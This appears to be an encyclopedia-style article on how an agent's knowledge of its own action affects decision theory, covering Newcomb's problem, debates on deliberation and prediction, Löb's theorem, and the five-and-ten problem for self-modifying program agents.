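# Whether a self-modifying agent can stay stable after learning its own action

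## How an agent can come to know its own action

In decision theory, own-action knowledge is an agent's certain or nearly certain belief, held before acting, about which action it will take. The standard example is a computer program that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The program's only goal is to get money, and it can read its own source code. It should take the $10. But its code already determines which bill it will take, so a program that reasons well enough about its code may learn its choice before it has compared the bills. If it learns that it will take the $5, it still needs a way to work out that the $10 would have been better, and the usual methods of valuing an action can fail in this case.

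The problem arises because the program is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sits outside it and interacts with it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and choose the input with the best output. Emmy lives inside her environment, and her decision is one more event in it. Because a deterministic agent takes only one action in a given situation, Emmy has no such function to try different inputs on. Her action is a single fact, which she could learn as she learns other facts.

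Demski and Garrabrant study this case because they think it exposes a gap in the theory of choice that appears even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They are not motivated by worry that future machines will have trouble with it.

### Three routes to the knowledge

An agent can deduce its action from its own code by finding a proof, which can skip most of the program's steps. It cannot do so by running a complete copy of itself to the end, because the copy would reach the same step and start a copy of its own. Standard Bayesian models assign probability 1 to every logical truth without searching for proofs, so a Bayesian agent that knows its source code should already know its action, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. An agent with limited powers of deduction can still learn its action if it happens to find the proof before it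 acts. Deduction also gives the strongest form of this knowledge, because it makes the other action logically impossible, while other kinds of evidence only make it unlikely.

An agent that has never seen its own code can still learn its action from a revealed prediction, in which another party works out the action and announces it. How certain the agent can be depends on the predictor's record with agents that heard the forecast before acting, because a forecast of what an uninformed agent would do concerns a different situation. Unlike in deduction, someone also decides what to disclose to the agent.

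The most familiar way is to generalise from past behaviour. An agent that has taken the left-hand path every morning for years will expect to take it again today. The agent can become nearly certain this way, but not fully certain. It also has almost no evidence about what happens when it goes right, because nearly all its experience is of going left.

### Expected value and Newcomb's problem

Whether any of this matters depends on how the agent values its actions. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's taking it. Brad Armendt gives the formula, from Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, in essentially this form:

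V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A & Cᵢ)

The Cᵢ are the possible consequences of action A, and P(Cᵢ | A) is the agent's degree of belief in Cᵢ given that it takes A. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It comes in several versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adopts one that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972:

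U(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here each Sᵢ is a possible state of the world, and A > Sᵢ is the counterfactual "if the agent took A, Sᵢ would hold."

The two formulas give different results in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

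| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and value is measured in dollars. EDT values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it recommends taking one. Any accuracy above 50.05% gives the same recommendation. CDT treats the contents as fixed. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and the dispute remains open.

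### Four ways the knowledge does harm

The simplest failure is that an action's value can be undefined. Probability theory defines P(S | A) as P(S & A) / P(A), which requires P(A) to be nonzero. If an agent is certain it will not take A, then P(A) = 0 and the formula gives 0/0. An EDT agent that has become certain it will take both of Newcomb's boxes therefore cannot assign a value to taking only one.

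CDT's formula has no such denominator, but it needs counterfactuals. On Stalnaker's account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the nearest possible world where its antecedent holds. By convention, it is also true if its antecedent holds in no possible world. If a program's code provably takes the $5, and no possible world contains that program taking the $10, then "if it took the $10, it would gain $10" and "if it took the $10, it would gain nothing" both count as true. CDT then has no single value for taking the $10 to compare with the value of taking the $5.

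A bad choice can also be self-confirming when the agent undervalues an action for a poor reason, never takes it, and so never gets the experience that would correct the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent confident that it almost always goes left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that damage would make it fare badly in many other ways. So the agent concludes that going right is bad, and goes left. Its probability of going right is above zero and every value in the calculation is defined, but the result is no guide to what lies on the right-hand path. The effect can be stronger when the agent reasons by deduction. A program may find a valid proof that taking the $10 leads to $0, when the proof holds only because the program goes on to take the $5. Researchers call this a spurious proof.

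In other problems, becoming certain of any choice makes another look better. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed the best-known case in 1978. A man in Damascus has an appointment with Death at midnight and can stay or leave for Aleppo. Death predicts which city he will be in, is right nine times in ten, and waits there. The man cares only about surviving. Once he is certain that he will stay, CDT gives staying a value of 0.1 and leaving a value of 0.9. If he becomes certain that he will leave, the values swap. Neither action is ratifiable, meaning that neither still looks best once he is certain he will take it. The problem comes from knowing his own choice, since his values are all defined and he has made no error about the setup.

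The last failure is that whoever selects the information can steer the agent. Suppose a program takes the $5 after hearing that it will take the $5, and takes the $10 after hearing that it will take the $10. Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning that each remains true after the program reacts to it. A predictor can therefore truthfully announce either one, and its choice determines which bill the program takes. An agent that always did the opposite of what it heard would escape this control, because no forecast it heard could be accurate, but the same policy would obviously serve it badly in other situations. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent also has some control, because the way it responds to forecasts determines which ones can come true. Updateless decision theory, which follows the response policy that looked best before any observation, builds on this point.

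### What a stable design must do

A stable decision procedure must give every available action a defined value and choose well in ordinary problems, even after the agent learns what it will do. In an ordinary problem, such as the choice between the two bills, the payoff depends only on the agent's action and not on anyone's prediction. Newcomb's problem is excluded because philosophers disagree about what choosing well there would be, so a procedure could count as stable whether it took one box or two.

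It is easy to give every action a defined value if nothing else is required. Suppose a designer patches an EDT program so that every undefined value becomes $0. A program convinced that it will take the $5 values the $5 bill at $5 and the $10 bill at $0, so it takes the $5. Its belief comes true, but it has made the worse choice. If the designer replaces undefined values with $1,000 instead, a program convinced that it will take the $5 takes the $10, and a program convinced that it will take the $10 takes the $5. Neither belief comes true, which makes the case similar to Death in Damascus.

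Knowing its own action does not always harm an agent. A person who knows she will take a $10 bill over a $5 bill might have absurd beliefs about the alternative. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, she thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief does no harm because it counts against the worse option. But a formal agent can know that it will take the $5 and hold an absurd belief that counts against the $10. A test of stability has to include that case, not only cases where the agent already expects to choose correctly.

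### Provability and Löb's theorem

Studying the deductive route exactly requires an exact account of what a program can prove about itself. Most of this work uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians assign a code number to every sentence and every proof, so a formula of arithmetic can express "there is a number that codes a proof of sentence P", usually abbreviated □P.

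The same kind of coding works for computer programs, so "this program outputs 5" becomes a sentence about numbers. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* proves that even a theory much weaker than PA can represent every computable function, so PA can prove what any deterministic program that halts will output. A proof of such an agent's action therefore always exists, but whether the agent finds it before acting depends on how long it searches and in what order.

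Provability in PA obeys three conditions:

- if PA proves P, then PA proves □P;
- PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q);
- PA proves □P → □□P.

PA does not in general prove □P → P, even though everything it proves about the numbers is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P, so PA proves □P → P only in the trivial case where it already proves P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Martin Löb found this result in 1955 in answer to a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability.

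Assume PA proves □P → P. A standard construction gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to S.
2. By the third condition, the provability of S is itself provable.
3. By the second condition, those two facts combine to make P provable. So PA proves □S → □P.
4. By assumption PA proves □P → P, and therefore it proves □S → P.
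5. But □S → P is equivalent to S. So PA has proved S, and by the first condition it proves □S.
6. From □S and □S → P, PA proves P.

The Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* compares the theorem's proof with a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". The joke's reasoning is paradoxical, but it becomes a legitimate proof when truth is replaced with provability and □P → P is added as an assumption. When P is a contradiction, Löb's theorem yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

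Löb's theorem, a fact about arithmetic, bears on choice because an agent's proofs can affect its actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Suppose finding a proof of P would lead the agent to act in a way that makes P true. If the agent's proof system can prove this, the theorem's premise holds and the system also proves P, whether or not P is good for the agent.

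### Self-modification as the choice of a successor

An agent that can rewrite its code can also act by choosing its successor, the program that runs after the rewrite. Leaving the code alone means choosing a successor identical to the current program. The agent values each possible successor by what would happen if that program ran. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents of this kind, which treat their own future versions as an ordinary part of the environment.

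An agent uses its current decision procedure to decide whether to rewrite itself, so faults in that procedure can affect the decision. An EDT agent that is certain it will not rewrite itself gets 0/0 when it tries to calculate the value of the rewrite, even if the rewrite would fix this division by zero. An agent may also want assurance that whatever its successor proves is true before it hands over control. If the successor reasons in the same formal system, that system would have to prove □P → P for every P, which Löb's theorem shows it can do only if it is inconsistent.

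## Whether a deliberating agent can believe in advance what it will choose

All the failures described so far start with an agent that believes something about its own action before it has chosen. Several philosophers deny that a rational agent can be in this position, a thesis Isaac Levi called "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek, who attacks the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), states it more exactly as the claim that an agent cannot rationally have credences, or degrees of belief, about what it will do while it is deliberating about what to do. On this view, a diner choosing between red and white wine cannot rationally be two-thirds confident that she will order the red. Her companion can be, and she could have been that morning, because the thesis applies only to the person choosing, while she chooses. If the thesis is right, an agent that knows its own action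 while deliberating is already reasoning badly, and a designer might hope to prevent all these failures by forbidding such knowledge.

### Levi's and Spohn's arguments

Levi's central argument, as Gaifman (1999) reports it in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, is that an agent that is certain it will not take an action has ruled that action out, so it is no longer one of the agent's options. An agent that knows its choice therefore has nothing left to deliberate about.

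This argument applies only to certainty, since someone who is 70% confident of ordering the red still regards the white as possible. It may not cover every belief of probability 1 either. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) distinguishes probability 1 from absolute certainty, which rules out every alternative as a serious possibility. For example, the proportion of heads in an infinite series of fair tosses converges to one half with probability 1, but nobody has to treat the other outcomes as impossible. EDT still divides by zero when an action has probability 0, even if the agent regards that action as possible.

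Wolfgang Spohn went further in 1977 and objected to assigning any probability to one's own acts. He restated his reason in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), arguing that a model of a decision should contain only what bears on the decision. An agent forms an intention from its beliefs and desires. It may then infer that it will act as it intends, but the model should leave this inference out because it comes after the intention and so could not have helped form it.

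Both men also argued from betting. Since Frank Ramsey's work of 1926, many theorists have understood a person's degrees of belief in terms of the bets that person would accept. Suppose a woman is about to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and someone offers her a free bet that pays $20 if she takes the $5. She accepts the bet and takes the $5, for a total of $25, even if she had felt sure a moment earlier that she would take the $10. We can infer from her acceptance that she prefers $25 to $10, but not what she expected to do.

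Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, work through the general case. An agent can accept or decline a gamble A, and can also take a bet that pays γ if it accepts A and δ if it declines. If it takes the bet, accepting A is worth γ plus the expected value of A, and declining A is worth δ. The agent's credence that it will accept A appears in neither value, so we cannot infer that credence from its choice.

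Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that offering a bet can change how likely the agent is to act. He argues that this makes bets a poor way to measure the agent's belief about what it will choose, but that the belief may still exist. This reply works unless bets define what a credence is, as Liu and Price think they do in Ramsey's model. The betting argument therefore cannot settle whether an agent has such beliefs in a sense not defined by bets.

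### Gaifman's paradoxes

Gaifman defends the prohibition differently, by arguing that reasons which refer to one's own choosing are circular. He begins with a puzzle called the Irrational Man. Mr. Z offers Adam two boxes that hold $10 each, and Adam may take the left-hand box or both. Mr. Z then promises a bonus of $100 if Adam acts irrationally. Adam trusts him completely and knows him to be a perfect reasoner. A choice is irrational, in the sense the puzzle needs, if the agent believes that another option would be better. The payoff therefore depends on what Adam thinks as well as on what he takes:

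| | Adam thinks this choice is best | Adam thinks the other choice is better |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $10 | $110 |
| Takes both boxes | $20 | $120 |

Suppose Adam takes one box because he expects to collect $110. He is doing what he thinks best, which is rational, so he forfeits the bonus and gets $10. If he foresees this and takes both boxes instead, hoping that choice will count as irrational and earn him $120, he is again doing what he thinks best, and he gets $20. Either way, he regrets his choice at once, because the other one now looks like the irrational choice that would have earned the bonus.

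Adam may conclude that no reasoned choice can win the bonus, ignore the offer and take both boxes for $20. But if taking both boxes is the only rational choice, then taking one box would be irrational and would win the bonus, so the original problem returns. Tossing a coin doesn't help either. If tossing is rational, it forfeits the bonus, and taking both boxes is better.

The liar paradox has the same structure. "This sentence is false" is true if it is false, and false if it is true. Calling it neither true nor false avoids that contradiction, but a sentence that is neither is not true, so "This sentence is not true" then seems to be true. Gaifman answers that such a sentence has no truth-conditions, so there is nothing to evaluate. Likewise, he thinks, Mr. Z's promise gives Adam no condition he can aim to meet, so Adam should disregard it and take both boxes because $20 is more than $10.

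The parallel with the liar sentence ends once Adam has acted, because anyone can then check whether he met Mr. Z's condition, while the liar sentence never acquires a truth-value. If he had taken one box on a whim, while thinking that taking both would be better, he would have received $110, probably to his surprise. The condition is meaningless only when Adam tries to reason from it. Gaifman compares it to the kind of remark G. E. Moore made famous. Anyone except Moore can coherently say that there is a finch in the garden but Moore does not believe it.

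In a companion puzzle, the Rational Man, Mr. Z pays the $100 bonus if Adam acts rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects $120 and gets it, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take both. If the second box were locked and someone charged $11 to open it, paying would be irrational, because he would spend $11 to gain $10, and he would lose the bonus. The puzzle corresponds to "This sentence is true", which leads to no contradiction but gives a logician just as little to evaluate.

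Cassandra's paradox replaces the artificial promise with an ordinary forecast. Clive asks Eve for a loan of $1,000 and offers $500 in interest. Cassandra, who has a good record of predicting people's behaviour, warns Eve that the loan will probably go badly. She also predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway. Gaifman supplies these numbers, with the value of not lending set at 0:

| If Eve lends | Value to Eve | Eve's first estimate | Cassandra's estimate |
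|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Eve loses the money | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Eve averages the two sets of probabilities, giving Cassandra a weight of 0.8 because of her record. Lending then has an expected value of −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing makes Cassandra's prediction about her false, which damages Cassandra's record and lowers her weight, say to 0.7. At that weight lending has an expected value of 0.36, so Eve should lend. If she lends, the prediction comes true, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and Eve should have refused.

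Gaifman breaks the circle by denying that Eve can use Cassandra's advice to guide her choice and also treat that choice as evidence of how good the advice is. Eve should ignore the second prediction, keep the weight at 0.8 and refuse the loan. Others can add the failed prediction to Cassandra's record later.

### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman draws his acyclicity principle from these cases. An agent's reasons for choosing an action may refer to the available options, but they must not refer essentially to the agent's choice among them, except through signalling. A reference is essential if the agent cannot restate the reason without it. Signalling covers cases where the choice matters because of what someone else will believe about it. For example, a man may meet a friend at the airport, though she needs no help, so that she will know he chose to come.

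Gaifman also supports the principle with an argument that does not depend on the paradoxes: an agent can bring about A, but not its own reasons for A. If Mr. Z promises Adam $100 for making A true, Adam has a reason to do A. If Mr. Z instead promises the money for *choosing* A, Adam can do A and appear to have chosen it, but he cannot choose A for the sake of choosing it.

The principle forbids a deliberating agent to use a probability for its own choice, because such a probability refers to the choosing. Levi's and Spohn's prohibitions both follow from this. The ban also covers probabilities that the agent could infer from other facts. Gaifman requires the agent's choice to be probabilistically independent of every event that the agent thinks the choice has no bearing on. The agent can still assign probabilities to other people's choices and to its own past and future choices.

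How much the principle rules out depends on what the agent thinks it cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the box. If Eve judges that her choice has no bearing on the contents, the principle makes her choice and the contents independent, and even EDT recommends taking both boxes. Gaifman thinks that Eve could no longer judge this after watching enough people play, and he would take one box. So the principle blocks circular reasoning only after the agent has settled what it can influence, which is the question that divides causal from evidential theorists.

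### Replies from Joyce and Hájek

In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce replies to Levi that agents do have beliefs about their own acts during deliberation, but that these beliefs play no part in justifying what they choose. The arithmetic supports him, because the probability of the act A doesn't appear in CDT's formula and cancels out of EDT's. The version of CDT's formula in Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) weights only hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. For EDT, suppose an agent gives probability 0.2 to taking A, and 0.15 to taking A and getting a good result. The probability of a good result given A is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. If the agent becomes more inclined towards A, and the two figures triple to 0.6 and 0.45, the ratio is still 0.75.

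Gaifman, who credits Spohn with the same observation, adds that each act must have a positive probability, because a probability of zero cannot be cancelled. The argument therefore covers an agent that leans towards one action, but not one that has become certain of it. CDT also has a gap, because the probabilities of Joyce's hypotheses can change with the agent's expectations about itself, as they do for the man in Damascus. Some theorists therefore ask whether an action is ratifiable.

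Joyce also thinks that agents need these beliefs, because a person cannot regard herself as free to do A unless she believes that deciding on A will cause her to do it. He takes beliefs about one's own decisions to be self-fulfilling. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) concludes that a deliberating agent may believe what it likes about its own act, because the belief is so closely tied to the act's immediate causes. This doesn't help the program that comes to believe it will take the $5, since that belief would be self-fulfilling too.

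Hájek objects that the thesis conflicts with how probability normally works. Bayesians change a credence only in response to evidence, usually by conditioning on it. If the diner is 50% confident in the afternoon that she will order red wine, the thesis implies that this credence vanishes when she starts deliberating and reappears when she stops, though she has learned nothing to justify either change. Even while deliberating, she surely thinks herself more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

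The ban also extends to propositions that nobody is deliberating about. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry must equal his credence that he will go to Iraq, so the ban rules out both. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever she chooses, and is 50% confident that the million is there. Those two opinions commit her to a probability x of taking one box, because 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.5 only when x = 0.5.

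Hájek concedes that defenders could accept all these consequences. Katia Vavova's reply, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the puzzle that makes people believe it.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

Liu and Price argue that the two sides often mean different things by "credence" and "belief". If a credence is what Ramsey's bets measure, a deliberating agent has none about its present act. But if the agent carries a digital assistant that keeps a running estimate of what its owner will do, and we count the pair as the agent, then it does have credences about its acts. Similarly, Joyce classifies intentions as a kind of belief and Ramsey does not, so what Joyce calls a belief about the present act is only an intention for Ramsey.

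Liu and Price also point to a principle, which Joyce accepts, that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence it has about what it is likely to do. They consider this principle more fundamental than the ban on credences and explain it by a general feature of self-knowledge. Someone who wonders whether she believes it is raining considers the weather, not her own mind. Similarly, someone who wonders what she is about to do considers what to do. Unlike the original thesis, the principle permits an agent to know what it will do and only excuses it from using that knowledge. This difference matters for an agent that cannot avoid having the knowledge.

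In *Prediction And Decision*, a talk to the Aristotelian Society in May 2026, Pamela Hieronymi rejects even the milder idea that prediction and decision belong to different standpoints. Her handout, *Decision and Prediction*, describes her target as the claim that it is impossible, irrational or somehow problematic to decide something while regarding it as certain. She answers with "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. In one, a man's therapist is sure that he will make a particular momentous decision, and he believes her. He still has to work through the reasons and decide, and his confidence in her forecast grows as he does so.

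A defender of the standpoints might say that he must see the future as open in order to decide. Hieronymi replies that "open" can mean either that the future depends on his decision or that it is uncertain. Deciding requires only the first, because he may also be certain of what he will decide. Deciding whether to die eventually is pointless because the outcome does not depend on the decision, not because it is certain. A prediction never replaces a decision. If neuroscientists put a chip in a woman's brain and tell her that they will make her decide to go for a walk at lunchtime, believing them will not get her walking. She must still decide to walk, for reasons that count in favour of walking.

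Her examples show that an agent can be certain of an act and still choose it well. The man with the therapist can weigh the reasons against his decision even though he is sure how it will turn out. The examples depend on this ability, which the failing EDT program lacks. Once the program has given an action probability 0, it has no value for that action to weigh, because it calculates each action's value from the same probabilities that contain the prediction.

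Planning around one's later acts is much less controversial. In Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), someone would like to call his mother on Mother's Day but has a reason not to, because he expects from past calls that he will say something hurtful. An agent that expects its present code to choose badly tomorrow could reason the same way about rewriting it today, and neither Levi's thesis nor Gaifman's principle rules this out.

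### Spohn's reflexive theory

Spohn later qualified his ban on agents assigning probabilities to their own choices. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* he notes that people predict their own actions as they predict other people's, for instance from the habit of brushing their teeth at bedtime. An agent that has planned what to do in different circumstances can also work out how likely it is to carry out each part of the plan.

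Spohn's new theory uses causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects. In an ordinary decision graph, no arrow leads into the agent's action, because the agent sets it. Spohn's reflexive graph adds a node for the decision, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. The decision is the only direct cause of the action, but it can also have other effects.

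The toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, illustrates the effect of the extra node. A scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the money whether or not you later drink. In the ordinary graph, drinking causes only illness, so by noon you would have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight. In the reflexive graph, a firm decision before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink then gets you $10,000 and a few hours' illness, provided that the decision includes refusing to reconsider.

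Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. The agent's decision to take one box causes both its action and the prediction, so a causal decision theorist should take one box. If we delete the decision node from the graph, an arrow appears from the action to the earlier prediction. Spohn attributes this arrow to their common cause, not to backward causation. The account requires the agent to have been committed to taking one box before the predictor acted, even if it first hears of the boxes later. Spohn admits that this requirement may be the account's weak point, but suggests that a rational agent can discover by deliberating that it was committed all along.

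An agent with such a model knows its present decision situation with probability 1, but that situation is only one node in the model, and a model cannot contain all of itself as a part. Spohn answers that the node stands for a smaller model, obtained by deleting the present decision node and then cutting every arrow into the actions it decides. The smaller model has no probabilities for those actions, so the old ban still holds there, while in the larger model the action can be an effect like any other.

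### Whether a program can obey the norm

To build the ban into a program, a designer would have to specify which beliefs it covers. Suppose the program may not assign any probability to the sentence "this program takes the $5". Hájek's objection about spreading then becomes much more serious. If PA proves this sentence, then it also proves that the sentence is equivalent to every other theorem of PA, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Extending the ban to all provably equivalent sentences would therefore stop the program from assigning a probability to any theorem of PA. If the ban covered only the original sentence, the program could still believe others from which that sentence follows in a single step.

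Levi's argument does not cover what an agent should do once it knows its choice. If, before comparing the bills, the program finds a proof that it will take the $5, then on his account the $10 is no longer an option and deliberation is over. The program takes the $5 without breaking any rule. Amanda Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), considers a different claim, that full information about a free agent may not always make its action predictable, even if the agent uses no random procedure. A program that acts contrary to every prediction it makes about itself would be an example, but the program with the two bills is not built that way.

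Gaifman imagines a case closer to that of a program, in which his preferences and estimates are settled and only a slow calculation remains. A friend who knows them and calculates faster tells him that he will choose A, and he chooses A without finishing. He sees nothing circular in this, because he had already chosen to follow the result of the calculation and used his friend only as a computer. A program may take the same shortcut if it finds a proof of which bill is worth more, but not if the proof shows only which bill it will take, since that can depend on what the program does after finding the proof.

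The designer could therefore let the program learn its action but forbid it to use that knowledge as a reason, as Joyce's principle allows. This rule is easy to enforce when the knowledge appears as a premise. But a spurious proof can end in the sentence "if the program takes the $10, it gets $0", which mentions only an option and its result, as the acyclicity principle permits. The program's choice appears only in the derivation, so the program would have to inspect the derivation as well as the conclusion. It would then have to find out whether another derivation avoids the forbidden step, and that search might never end.

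## How a proof about one's own action makes itself true

Once the program with the two bills knows that it will take the $5, it can't assign any value to the $10 bill if it reasons with probabilities. If it reasons with proofs instead, it can derive a value of $0 for that bill, even though every step is valid.

### Dividing by zero

Let A be "the program takes the $10" and let B be "the program ends up with $10". If the program is certain that A is false, EDT's formula gives 0/0 for P(B | A).

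The laws of probability don't fill this gap. By the definition of conditional probability, P(B & A) = P(B | A) × P(A). When P(A) = 0, P(B & A) is also 0, so the equation becomes 0 = P(B | A) × 0, which holds for any value of P(B | A). A program could therefore set P(B | A) to 0, and so be certain that taking the $10 bill would not yield $10, without breaking any of these laws. The program would never discover its mistake, because it never takes the bill.

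A programmer can at least notice this failure, since the calculation stops with an error. Demski and Garrabrant consider the proof-based failure the bigger complication. In that case, the program gets a number for each bill, compares the numbers correctly and takes the $5.

### The five-and-ten problem

Their example, the five-and-ten problem, has two short programs. A is the agent, and U is the universe, which pays the agent whatever bill it takes. The arrow means "if … then".

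```
A():
    search, up to a time limit, for a proof of
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x > y
    if the search succeeds, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

Each program can refer to the code of both through quining, a technique for writing programs that can reproduce their own source code. The agent searches for a proof that the $5 is worth more, takes the $5 only if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5, although we would expect the search to fail because the $5 is plainly worth less.

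The proof applies Löb's theorem to this proposition P: "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P, or finds some other proof with x > y before it. In both cases the agent returns 5.
3. Given that A() = 5, the universe returns 5. So "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" is true.
4. Since the agent returned 5, "A() = 10" is false. In arithmetic, a conditional with a false antecedent is true, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true.
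5. Both parts of P are therefore true. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. This reasoning uses only elementary logic and the code of the two programs, so PA can reproduce it. PA proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. A proof of P therefore exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Step 1 only supposes that P is provable, but Löb's theorem turns a proof of "if P is provable, then P is true" into a proof of P. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces the hidden premise to the harmless-sounding claim that if the agent can prove it will take the $5, then it will take the $5.

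In step 2, □P means that a proof of some length exists, but the agent's search has a time limit, so it may not find that proof. Demski and Garrabrant require only that the agent have "enough" time. The ordinary version of Löb's theorem fits an agent that searches without limit, and such an agent finds the proof and takes the $5. For an agent with a time limit, a strict argument would need a version of the theorem about proofs below a given length.

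### Why the proof is valid

Step 4 relies on the material conditional, the "if" of formal logic, which is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. Given that the agent takes the $5, the conditionals about the two bills have these truth-values:

| Conditional | Truth-value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If A() = 5 then U() = 5 | True | Both parts are true |
| If A() = 5 then U() = 10 | False | The agent takes the $5 and gets $5 |
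| If A() = 10 then U() = 10 | True | It follows from the universe's code |
| If A() = 10 then U() = 0 | True | The agent does not take the $10 |

PA proves two conditionals about the $10 bill: if the agent takes it, the agent gets $10, and if the agent takes it, the agent gets $0. They are consistent because together they imply only that the agent does not take the $10, which is true. Only the first describes how the universe works, and it would be true whichever bill the agent took. The second would be false if the agent took the $10, so its truth depends on the choice the agent bases on it.

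Some readers conclude that the example discredits only this use of the material conditional. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to using a logical "if" as a counterfactual "if". That seems right, but it doesn't show what to use instead. Demski and Garrabrant point out that any action a deterministic program doesn't take is logically impossible, and most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover logically impossible antecedents. Later proposals, including *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, try to repair the conditional.

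### Why more thinking does not help

An agent with too little time to find the spurious proof takes the $10 by default. With more time, the same agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Adding even more time cannot undo this, because every proof available to a shorter search is also available to a longer one.

The agent also cannot discover a mistake in its beliefs, because it has none. P is true, the proof is valid, and PA is consistent. When the agent takes the $5, it receives $5, as it had proved. To notice the error in its choice, it would have to ask what would have happened if it had taken the $10, but it can express that question only as the conditional it has already proved.

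The agent can go wrong even if it knows the correct comparison. It can easily prove "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 10" by reading the universe's code. But this proof has x < y, so it doesn't stop the search, and the agent keeps looking for a proof that would make it take the $5.

### The default action

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by writing an agent that takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. By the same Löbian argument, the agent takes whichever bill requires a proof. If we swap the bills, so that the agent takes the $5 unless it proves that the $10 is worth more, it takes the $10. That choice is correct, although the agent could still be acting on a spurious proof, this time one that values the $5 at $0.

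Building this asymmetry into an agent is not unusual. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, notes that realistic agents usually cannot find the best action, let alone prove that it is best. A designer might instead build a "meliorizer", which takes a fallback action unless it can prove within a time limit that another action is better. If the fallback is taking the $10, the agent can prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields $1. It then takes the $5, which makes the conditional about the $10 vacuously true. An agent that keeps its present code unless it can prove a rewrite superior is also a meliorizer, with "change nothing" as its fallback.

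A satisficer, which only looks for an action that is good enough, avoids the problem. Suppose it acts only after proving that an action yields at least $7. To take the $5, it would have to prove "if A() = 5 then U() ≥ 7". Taking the $5 would make that sentence false, so a sound proof system cannot lead it to do so. According to Fallenstein, the difference is that a satisficer needs a theorem only about the action it takes, while a maximiser or meliorizer also relies on a theorem about an action it rejects. The drawback is that a satisficer accepts anything that meets its threshold. With a threshold of $3, it could take the $5 because it had correctly proved that $5 is enough.

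### The first examples on LessWrong

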